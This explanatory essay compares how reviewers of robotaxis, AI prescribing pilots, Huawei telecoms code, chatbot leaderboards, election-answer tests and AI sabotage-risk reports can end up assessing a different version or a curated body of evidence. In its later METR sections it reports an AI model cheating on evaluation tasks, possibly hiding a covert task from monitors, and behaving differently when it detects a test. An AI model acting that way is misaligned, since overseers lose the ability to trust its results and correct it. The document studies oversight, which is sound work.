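Companies have launched recent robotaxi services with limits on who can ride, where the cars go and how much the software does alone. Tesla opened its service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025 with a small fleet in one part of the city. Riders needed an invitation, and many were influencers and shareholders. An employee sat in the front passenger seat. Zoox, which Amazon owns, started in Las Vegas that September with free rides between a fixed set of destinations. In January 2026 Waymo, which Google's parent company owns, began admitting riders in Miami from a waiting list and served only part of the area. That month Tesla started giving a few rides in Austin with no employee in the car.

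A limited area misleads nobody if the company makes claims only about that area. Inviting fans affects what the public hears, since a shareholder may be slow to post a video of a bad turn. The employee in the car has the most direct effect on the safety record:

crashes that happen = crashes the software would have on its own × (1 − share that employees prevent)

If employees prevent nine crashes in ten, a fleet that has had two would have had about 20 without them. The crash record doesn't show what share they prevent, but a company can estimate it by replaying each takeover in a simulator to see whether the car would have hit something. Waymo did this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles in and around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. The cars had 18 actual collisions or lighter contacts, and the simulations added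 29 that operators had apparently prevented. Waymo's estimate of 47 was therefore 2.6 times what a reviewer would have found by counting only actual contacts. That estimate depends on the company's assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, and operators at another company might prevent a larger or smaller share.

Federal crash reports alone can't be used to calculate separate crash rates for supervised and unsupervised driving. Under a standing order first issued in 2021, the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report crashes that occur while an automated system is driving or within 30 seconds after it stops. The report form has a field for whether an operator was in the car, but the order does not require companies to report how many miles they drove with and without an operator, or the crashes that operators prevented. California has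 long required companies testing on its roads to report their mileage and each takeover, although companies have some discretion over which takeovers count.

The first rides without an employee may also be unrepresentative. A cautious company will first remove the employee where and when it trusts the software most. Good results from those rides would show that the software works in those conditions, but the rest of the fleet might still need supervision.

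### An acne app that writes prescriptions

Utah has written down how supervision of one AI service will decline, so a reviewer can work out what each stage can show. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular rules for a company. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York start-up, began using AI there to diagnose acne and issue new prescriptions, which normally only a licensed clinician may do. The office's director, Zach Boyd, said in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) that acne is very common and comparatively low-risk.

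Patients pay about $5 a month, scan their faces with an app and fill in a medical history. The software scores the acne and picks from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). It must refer some patients to a doctor, including those who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne. The state calls these referrals "hard stops".

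| Stage | What physicians check | What the data can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before it goes to a pharmacy | How often physicians accept the software's choice | What happens to patients when nobody corrects an error beforehand |
| Next 400 patients | Every prescription, in weekly reviews after it has gone out | Results for patients who received the software's own choice | Rare harms, and results when errors go uncorrected for longer than about a week |
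| After 500 patients | At least 10% of prescriptions each month | Ordinary practice, if the sample is random | Most errors in the other 90% |

In the first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Nolla can move on only if its physicians agree with at least 95 per cent of the software's prescriptions and the software has missed no hard stops. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the office must approve each step.

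### What 100, 400 and 10 per cent can prove

If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 89 to 98 per cent. Software with a true rate of 90 per cent would reach 95 agreements by luck about one time in 17. The test is better at stopping poor software than at telling a true rate of 93 per cent from one of 97. News reports differ on whether the 100 are patients or prescriptions. If they are prescriptions, several could be for one patient, and the results would give less information than 100 separate cases.

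Physicians' agreement with the software also depends on how they review its choices. A physician who sees the software's choice first may accept a cream they would not have chosen. Nolla could avoid this by having physicians write their own prescriptions before they see the software's. If two reviewers each agree with 95 per cent of the software's choices, they might both agree with as few as 90 per cent.

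The hard-stop rule is less strict than it sounds. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the software catches all ten, it could still be missing up to about a quarter of such patients. Software with a miss rate of 26 per cent would catch ten in a row about one time in 20. The result also would not show how the software handles patients who give a false age or do not mention a pregnancy.

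Outcomes in the first stage, such as how many patients develop a bad rash, reflect supervision, because the two physicians will have removed any prescription they thought harmful. The second stage gives the first evidence about patients who received what the software chose, although physicians still review every prescription within about a week. If they agree with 388 of the 400, or 97 per cent, the confidence interval runs from about 95 to 98 per cent, which would be much better evidence on routine cases than the first stage can provide. Rare harms could still be missed, since a serious reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 would have about a 61 per cent chance of not appearing among the first 500 patients.

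In the third stage, if Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are seriously wrong, a random 10 per cent sample will miss all ten about 35 per cent of the time, because each error has a 90 per cent chance of being left out. With three such errors, it will miss them all 73 per cent of the time. The state also requires physicians to review every reported adverse event, which helps when patients recognise and report a problem. A sample that the company chose itself could miss errors far more often, just as a distributor's choice of depots can mislead an inspector.

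Nolla's tests before launch were much larger. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports an agreement rate of over 96 per cent in its internal tests. If that rate comes from all 10,000 cases, chance would shift it by less than half a point. The larger uncertainty is whether those cases resemble the people who will subscribe, who will use their own phones in ordinary home lighting and may not fully remember their medical histories. The 500 pilot patients provide a less precise estimate than the internal tests, but a more relevant one.

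### Early results from an older pilot

Utah has already published supervised results for another company, Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions that a clinician has written. The service started in January 2026 with physicians checking every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor. The physicians thought 69 per cent of these referrals were appropriate and the rest too cautious. Overall, the first reviewing physician accepted the software's decision about 85 per cent of the time.

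The state also reported a higher figure of 97 per cent, the share of recommended renewals that either the first physician or a second one found appropriate. The second physician reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so this review could raise the figure but not lower it. Under Nolla's 95 per cent rule, Doctronic would fail by the lower figure and pass by the higher one.

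The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, clinicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This is a good reason not to demand 100 per cent agreement, but agreement is also an imperfect measure of whether patients did well. In an update about three months into the pilot, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that the office had no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

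Utah officials also cited the supervised phase of a pilot when answering concerns about unsupervised use. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. One of its concerns was that software would authorise renewals without enough clinical oversight. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal in the first phase. That was true, but it did not show what would happen once the software began sending renewals directly to pharmacists, which is the purpose of the pilot. The two bodies now have a joint working group, and HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

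The state later corrected another weakness in the Doctronic agreement. Originally the software could move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 for each of the 191 medicines on its list. A good overall score could have come almost entirely from a few common drugs. Each group of medicines now has to reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance.

### The case for staged supervision

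Utah's approach lets regulators find out what the software does before patients depend on it. Physicians can stop a bad prescription in the first stage, and a wrong acne cream in the second will usually do limited harm before the weekly review. The state says a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance. Companies must report a serious adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and either one pauses the software's independent prescribing and restores full physician review. Keeping full review permanently would give up much of the possible benefit, since an ordinary dermatologist's visit costs $150 to $300, according to HealthDay, and officials expect a growing shortage of clinicians. Regulators also need some unsupervised use to learn how the software performs on its own, and starting with acne creams is better than starting with drugs that can kill.

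Critics worry about what comes after the first approval. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, called the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" and urged wariness even about refills. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). At Nolla, Fadul hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. Results from 500 adults using creams would not support either expansion, just as results from Opower's first ten sites were a poor guide to the next 101.

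The standard of proof also varies between Utah's pilots. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must exceed 98 per cent agreement on its first 250 requests and 99 per cent on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Nolla, whose software starts new treatments, needs 95 per cent. The difference may be reasonable, since a wrong antidepressant can do far more harm than a wrong face cream, but because of it, reviewers learn little from knowing only that a company has passed a stage.

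### What would justify an extension

Continuing the Nolla pilot for another year with similar patients would need less evidence than widening it. Results from the second stage, in which physicians choose treatments before seeing the software's choice, would be a reasonable basis for continuing if they held up for each medicine as well as on average. The hard stops need a separate test, because few real patients will trigger them. Outside evaluators could submit invented patients who ought to be referred. If the software caught all 300 out of 300, they could be fairly confident that its miss rate was below 1 per cent. Utah already plans for independent auditors to stress-test the safeguards.

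To learn whether withdrawing physicians harms patients, the state could randomly assign some new patients to full review while the software prescribes directly to the rest. The two groups would be alike apart from the supervision, so a difference in side effects or recovery would measure the effect of physician review. If 3 per cent of patients under full review had to stop treatment because of a reaction, the state would need about 1,500 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 5 per cent in the other group. That is about 3,000 patients in total, six times as many as Nolla's first two stages cover.

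A new age group or type of drug should begin again with full review, because results from earlier patients cannot show how the software handles it. Changes to the software raise a similar question even if the patients stay the same. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that, after physicians judged many referrals too cautious, the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The evidence from before such a change is that physicians mostly accept the renewals the cautious settings allow. The additional renewals would come from cases the software had previously sent to a doctor, and the first phase provides no record of what happens when the software decides those cases alone.

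## When the version reviewed is not the version in use

If Doctronic adjusts its software to approve more renewals, the physicians will have checked a version that patients no longer use. British security experts found the same problem in telecoms equipment and spent about ten years trying to solve it for one supplier.

### A laboratory for reading Huawei's code

Huawei, a Chinese company, is one of the world's largest suppliers of telecoms equipment. It came to prominence in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network, and it later supplied Vodafone, EE, O2 and others. In 2010 Huawei and the British government agreed on ways to manage the risks to national security. That November Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where experts could look for weaknesses in its products.

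Huawei owns the centre and pays for it, but the staff need the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and their first obligation is to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* explains that the government added the board in 2014, after a parliamentary committee called for closer supervision. A GCHQ executive chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Every year the accountants Ernst & Young check whether Huawei's headquarters interferes with the centre, and they have found no major concerns.

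Because the centre's analysts work for Huawei, the outside reviewers in this case are the board and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that directs the technical work. The NCSC has the final say on which products the analysts examine, so Huawei can't steer them towards its best ones. In its *Annual Report 2021*, however, the board complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice in practice during 2020.

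### Why the code has to match the equipment

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into compiled software, machine instructions that a phone mast can run but that people can read only with great difficulty. The analysts in Banbury mainly study source code, while the networks run compiled software. If their copy of the source code is missing files or comes from last year's version, the analysts could find every fault in it and still miss a fault in the equipment on the mast.

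The analysts can check by compiling the software in their own laboratory, using the source code, compiler and settings that Huawei supplies. They then compare the result with the file that Huawei distributes to network operators. The board calls a successful comparison "binary equivalence". The two files can differ, for example because the compiler stamps each one with the time, but the analysts must be able to explain the differences. Someone also has to confirm that the operators have installed the distributed file.

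A match means that whatever the analysts learned from the source code, good or bad, applies to the equipment in use, but it does not make the software secure.

### Ten years of trying to match them

The centre first tried to match a product in 2011 and failed. According to the board's *Annual Report 2020*, it failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending Banbury only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to send all the code. By the end of 2017 it had redelivered the code for every product, and the analysts found that all the new packages contained more code than the old ones.

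A delivery team might send only the purchased features for innocent reasons, and the board does not accuse Huawei of hiding anything. But the centre had worked from incomplete code for years, while the board was telling ministers, as in 2015, that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated. The board had good evidence that the analysts were skilled and independent, but skill and independence could not make up for the missing code.

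Having the complete source code did not solve the problem, because Huawei could not reliably compile it into the same software twice. Huawei and the centre examined in detail four products from different parts of the range. After much work on both sides, the analysts could rebuild one of them, a piece of broadband equipment, according to the board's *Annual Report 2018*. The board expected operators to install the matched version and the remaining products to follow by mid-2020.

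No operator installed the matched version. It depended on other software versions that British networks didn't have, as the board's *Annual Report 2019* explains. After seven years of effort, it was the only software that the analysts had traced back to its source code.

The analysts then investigated how Huawei built its software. They found that:

- the computers that did the compiling still held leftovers from earlier jobs;
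- some of the tools could produce different results from the same input;
- some components with the same version number differed significantly from one another.

Comparing version numbers could mislead a reviewer, because two Huawei components could share a number and contain different code. The centre had described many of these faults in a 2016 report, but Huawei rejected the findings at the time.

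| Year examined | Builds matched to their source code | The board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | None | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | One, not yet installed by any operator | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | One, which no operator could install | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | Eight | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | Eight supplied during the year, as planned | Progress on known faults, but no overall improvement in software quality |

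### Why the board gave only limited assurance

In 2018 the board lowered its assurance, partly because the link between source code and equipment was missing and Huawei relied on old third-party software whose support would end before the products did. By 2019 analysts had also reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in a year, and some faults from earlier versions had survived into newer ones. The NCSC could not be confident that a fault fixed in one build would also disappear from the others. It attributed the defects to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state.

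Eight matched builds therefore did not restore full assurance. They gave the NCSC confidence that the analysts had inspected the software running in those cases, but the analysts had often found problems in it. There were also few matches. The centre evaluated 42 products in 2019, so even if each matched build belonged to a different product, they covered only 19 per cent of that number.

The board had another reservation. It called the matching "a bespoke project", meaning that Huawei produced matches for British reviewers through special effort, whereas a well-run company would get them automatically from its normal way of building software. The NCSC therefore doubted that the matches would last. Huawei promised matches for all the network products it officially released in Britain from December 2020. A showcase site can benefit from extra resources in the same way, for example if head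 office lends a depot an extra checker.

Even with a perfect matching system, the analysts would have had a lot to review. In 2019 four British operators were running five versions of the same Huawei 5G base station, and the analysts had to examine each one. Huawei said all five came from one global product line, but the board had seen no evidence for this, so the centre could not rely on reviews in other countries.

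Customers can also create a mismatch. One operator installed a Huawei text-messaging system despite problems with the evaluation, expecting to upgrade to the next version, which the centre would evaluate. By 2018 it had still not moved to a version that the centre could evaluate. Testing for a particular customer can also mislead. Huawei sometimes tested software in the exact configuration an operator planned to use. This made the software more reliable in that configuration, but the board warned that it might hide faults that would appear when the settings changed or an attacker got in.

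Huawei accepted much of the criticism. After the 2018 report it said it was grateful for the feedback and would address the issues, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Puts Huawei on the Naughty Step for Security Issues*. In 2019 the board noted Huawei's plan to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software, but called it a proposed budget for unspecified activities. Huawei made its strongest reply in 2020, when it called for reviewers to hold all suppliers to an equally tough standard (ITPro, *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*). John Gilmore, a long-standing American internet activist, had made a similar point in a mailing-list post, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure* (2020), describing the faults as typical of the whole industry. The centre examined only Huawei, so the board's reports show that Huawei fell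 short of what the NCSC expected, but not how its rivals would have done.

The government eventually acted because the products themselves were changing. American sanctions were forcing Huawei to replace American components, and in July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it might no longer be able to provide enough assurance about them. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced a legal order for 35 operators to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. Under the *Final Huawei Designated Vendor Direction*, operators may use the Huawei equipment that remains elsewhere in their networks only if it has first had a security evaluation.

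### A customised chatbot on a public leaderboard

Reviewers of chatbots usually have less access than the analysts in Banbury. They send questions to a company's servers and read the answers, and the company decides which version of the chatbot produces them.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of AI models that anyone could download. Its announcement highlighted the rating of one model, Maverick, on LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this site ask a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Meta's entry scored 1,417 and ranked second.

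Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, different from the one people could download. Small print in the announcement described it as optimised for conversation. Users noticed that it wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji, while the public version was plainer. When LMArena added the public version a few days later, it ranked 32nd.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. It changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers. Meta replied that the chat version was one of many custom variants it experiments with. It also denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions.

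Outsiders discovered the mismatch quickly because they could download Maverick and compare it with the leaderboard's version. If Maverick had run only on its developer's servers, they would have had to rely on the developer or the leaderboard to tell them.

LMArena's votes measure which answer people prefer and don't directly measure safety. A variant that wins votes by being friendly may be better or worse than the public version at refusing a dangerous request. Still, the case shows how easily a company can give judges one version and users another.

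### Twenty-seven private entries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study by researchers from the AI company Cohere and several universities, describes how LMArena let companies test unreleased models privately and publish only the results they chose. It identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before the release of Llama 4. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's contests, which could help a company tune a model to the kinds of question that voters ask. Cohere competes with these companies, so it had an interest in the outcome, although that does not make the counts wrong.

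Testing many variants raises the best score even if none is better than the others. If, for illustration, all 27 were equally good and random error shifted each rating by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high, because the company would be picking the luckiest variant. Under the site's formula, a 20-point lead means winning about 53 per cent of contests against an otherwise equal rival. Similar luck could have led OSHA to admit average firms to its model workplaces.

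LMArena disputed the study, saying it contained factual errors. It argued that any company could submit more models, so one that submitted fewer was not being treated unfairly, and that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because nobody else could test them. The effect of luck should also fade as new votes arrive after a model's release. But new votes would not have corrected the Llama 4 entry, because voters preferred the chat version and more votes would have measured that preference more precisely. The remedy was to rate the version that people could use.

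*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes the leaderboard as an academic project that became unexpectedly important, not as a fraud. It suggests that some of the leaderboard's problems grew gradually out of design choices and concessions to large companies. The researchers sent LMArena their recommendations before publishing.

### A voting test that may have missed some safeguards

Meta's variant made its model look better than the version on offer. A product can also look worse than it is if a reviewer tests it without the safeguards the company has added.

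Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group, on behalf of the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, tested how AI services answered voters' questions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that by late October the researchers had analysed 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search engine.

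NPR, the American public radio network, reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across questions of all kinds, including those about candidates, 5.1 per cent of answers contained at least one clear factual error.

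Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. When asked how to vote in a Michigan district, Claude gave deadlines for registering online and by post that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. Companies offer such interfaces so that other firms can build products on their models, and researchers use them to send thousands of identical questions automatically. A company's own chat app may add instructions, filters or web searches that the developer interface leaves out. Innovating for the Public Good answered that, in a separate internal study, it had compared Claude's responses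 through the developer interface with those on the web and found them comparable.

That is the right comparison, but its strength as evidence depends on how many questions it covered and whether the scorers knew which route each answer came through. If the web version made half as many mistakes as the other, about 105 questions through each route would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic said only that safeguards may have been missing, and did not show that the web version was more accurate. Any missing safeguards would have had to prevent about 70 per cent of Claude's errors to bring its error rate down to ChatGPT's.

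Results from the developer interface may be more relevant for people who use Claude through products that other companies have built on that interface. A reviewer can avoid the dispute over which route to test by reporting results for each one separately and estimating how many people use it.

The same objection applied to an earlier test, described in AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections threaten to keep voters from* (2024). Election officials and AI researchers put voting questions to five models through developer interfaces and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate. AP noted that this was not exactly how people use chatbots. Anthropic told AP that it planned to add a feature for accurate voting information because it did not retrain its model often enough to keep up with specific elections. Such a safeguard sits outside the model, so a test of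 the model alone could miss it.

NPR reporters posed as voters with different politics and questioned five chatbots. All five at first refused to recommend candidates. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked again, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates to match their views. A reviewer who asked only once would have recorded five successful refusals.

### Products that change during the test

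Even a reviewer who tests the right route can get results for a product that has since changed. States United, an American organisation that works on elections, began testing Google's AI answers and ChatGPT in autumn 2025 with 497 responses. It reports in *AI and Elections* that Google's service began replacing written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026, partway through the study. The change varied by topic and seemed more pronounced for elections.

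Between the autumn and winter rounds, the rate of verifiable factual errors that States United found fell from 6.9 per cent to zero for Google's service and from 8.2 per cent to zero for ChatGPT. Google's new format may partly explain its improvement, since a list of links makes few statements that could be wrong, but the format cannot explain ChatGPT's improvement. The autumn figures were out of date within months, and a reader who saw only the winter figures would have been surprised by the errors that Dewey Square Group found in ChatGPT the following October. ChatGPT did not necessarily get worse, because the two studies asked different questions and may have counted errors differently.

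In response to the October test, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections and was continuing to refine them. If so, the service had already changed by the time voters read that one in four answers was wrong. Someone would have to repeat the test to know how much better the answers had become.

### Copies given to evaluators before release

AI companies sometimes let outside evaluators test a new model before the public can use it. The evaluators receive access to a snapshot, a copy of the model at one point in its development. Early access gives the company time to fix the problems the evaluators find, but it also means they are testing an unfinished model. The company may train the model further, rewrite its instructions or add filters before launch.

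These changes can push the result in either direction. A filter added in the last week could block requests that the snapshot answered, so the report would make the product look more dangerous than it is. Further training could make the model more capable or less likely to refuse, and the report would then be too reassuring. Evaluators may also ask for a snapshot without filters, to learn what the model could do if somebody got round them. Such a test is valuable, but readers may mistake its findings about the model for findings about the product.

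Some of the Banbury method would carry over. A company can calculate a fingerprint of a model's file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. If the snapshot and the released model have the same fingerprint, the evaluators know that nobody has retrained the model. They would still need to confirm that the company's servers were running that file, which is the same problem as checking what an operator has installed on a mast. Instructions and filters are usually separate from the file and would need their own records.

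A fingerprint that does not match shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters. To find out, evaluators can put the same prompts to the snapshot and the released version. If the snapshot gave harmful answers to 2 per cent of the prompts and the released version to 5 per cent, about 590 prompts to each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. Computers can send that many quickly, so a repeat test costs far less than a medical trial with thousands of patients. The test requires the company to keep the snapshot available after launch, or the evaluators to keep its original answers.

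Repeating the test would not remove an observation effect, because a model may detect signs of a test and behave differently than it does with ordinary users.

Evaluators can at least make the limits of their evidence clear by stating which snapshot they tested, when, how they accessed it and which safeguards were on. The company can then publish a list of what it changed before launch. Neither step takes much effort, and together they would let readers see whether a favourable result comes from the product or from an earlier version.

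## What AI companies have shown outside reviewers

Anyone can question a released AI model, but much of what keeps a model safe happens inside the company that built it. Outsiders can't see how the company trained the model, which employees use unreleased versions, or who would notice if one of those versions misbehaved. The company holds this evidence and decides which parts a reviewer sees, much as the chemicals distributor chose the three depots.

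Anthropic has opened its records several times to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies what AI models can do and what harm they could cause. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models for its research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's published reviews explain how it got its evidence, so readers can tell what it tested itself from what it read and what Anthropic's staff told it.

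### The assurance checklist

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It used "sabotage" to mean harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and asked METR to criticise the argument. METR was therefore assessing Anthropic's own case, built on evidence that Anthropic had selected.

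METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the material Anthropic supplied: the full report, including the passages it planned to black out; a draft critique by an internal team; samples of data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour; and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. METR's own tests played a smaller part. It had already measured how long a software task Claude models could complete, but not for this review. It considered testing Anthropic's monitoring software on its own examples of misbehaviour, but decided against it after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the examples were too unlike what the software was meant to detect.

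However carefully METR read these documents, they could not show whether Anthropic had left something out. METR therefore asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist", a set of statements that METR expected its assessment to depend on. For each one, Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm the statement and briefly explain why. The statements included:

- nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly hide a dangerous ability;
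- the model had no surprising features, relevant to the risks, that METR did not know about;
- METR's access to the model was good enough to get results comparable to the best seen inside the company;
- Anthropic had held back nothing that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities.

The last statement is the most useful against selective evidence. A company can show a reviewer only favourable documents without lying, but it lies if it also confirms that nothing essential is missing. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which would give anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object.

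METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for its evaluation of GPT-5. Lucas Sato, who answered readers' questions about the report on that evaluation, explained that some of the checklist's wording had been redacted. For Anthropic, METR published the statements but could not publish the answers.

METR also wanted to ask the same questions of employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had done only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency. One interview is little evidence, and volunteers may be more comfortable than their colleagues with the company's position.

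Written follow-up questions achieved more. Anthropic first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, the notes a model produces while working through a problem. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its notes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This seems to have been an honest mistake, since Anthropic found the error itself and told METR, but the first answer would have misled a reviewer who asked nothing further. METR could not check some other answers, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

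Anthropic (2025) said it blacked out text that could help people misuse AI, and text that was commercially sensitive with too little public benefit to justify releasing it. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and found that the redactions were small and reasonable, and that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic also read METR's review before publication but made no changes to it.

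METR's review also changed Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of the review raised 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version raised 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic had dealt with the others. These changes improved the report, but readers of the final documents see fewer faults than METR originally found.

### A quicker review in March 2026

METR published its next review in March 2026, on Anthropic's sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared its report on 11 February, and METR returned a draft review two weeks later. The first review had taken more than nine weeks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) does not mention an assurance checklist or staff interviews. METR read the full report, with its five redacted passages, and the internal critique, then sent Anthropic more than two dozen written questions.

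Some of the answers did not favour the company. Anthropic told METR that one experiment had flawed methods and had probably overstated how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors. Anthropic also disclosed that its automated scan for training exercises that rewarded power-seeking had failed to run on 4 per cent of the exercises, which staff had then given a basic check by hand.

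METR's own measurements mattered more than they had in 2025. Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs of METR's software tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although METR's procedures for the two models differed. On another set of long tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs. From these and other examples, METR concluded that Anthropic's assessment could have missed further misbehaviour of similar severity. It said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests.

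METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It published one review of the report as first received and another of Anthropic's revised version, so the corrected faults stayed visible. METR (2026) advised readers to use the first review.

The publication terms gave Anthropic a general right to veto the review. METR explained that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only. Anthropic didn't use the veto, but METR reworded one minor point, possibly at Anthropic's request, that revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained the model. Because of the veto, readers can't tell whether a reviewer in METR's position could have published a damning review.

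### Sixteen employees and one question

In May 2026 METR reviewed another of Anthropic's arguments, that Opus 4.6 was not close to doing AI research by itself. A model that could might speed up AI development so much that safety work could not keep up. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that they could no longer measure its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

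METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey of 16 employees was weak evidence. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 had put the chance at 45 per cent, they would all have chosen that answer and the result would have looked unanimous. A company trying to establish that a risk is very low needs to distinguish 45 per cent from 1 per cent.

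The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Respondents read in the introduction that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached the danger threshold, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR had found in its own trials that people are poor judges of AI's effect on programmers, and it doubted that employees who had spent little time with the model could judge what it might do with better tools.

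Five of the 16 respondents had at first given answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only on inconvenient answers can bias a result even if every conversation is fair, because nobody checks whether the other respondents also misread the question.

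One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. Fifteen people had answered that the chance was below 50 per cent, and one had not answered. METR removed the objection from a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

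METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic had sent useful extra material, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how employees used it, but METR did not think this was enough either. It relied on its own evaluations and on the public having used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it taking over much of the work in a dangerous field of research.

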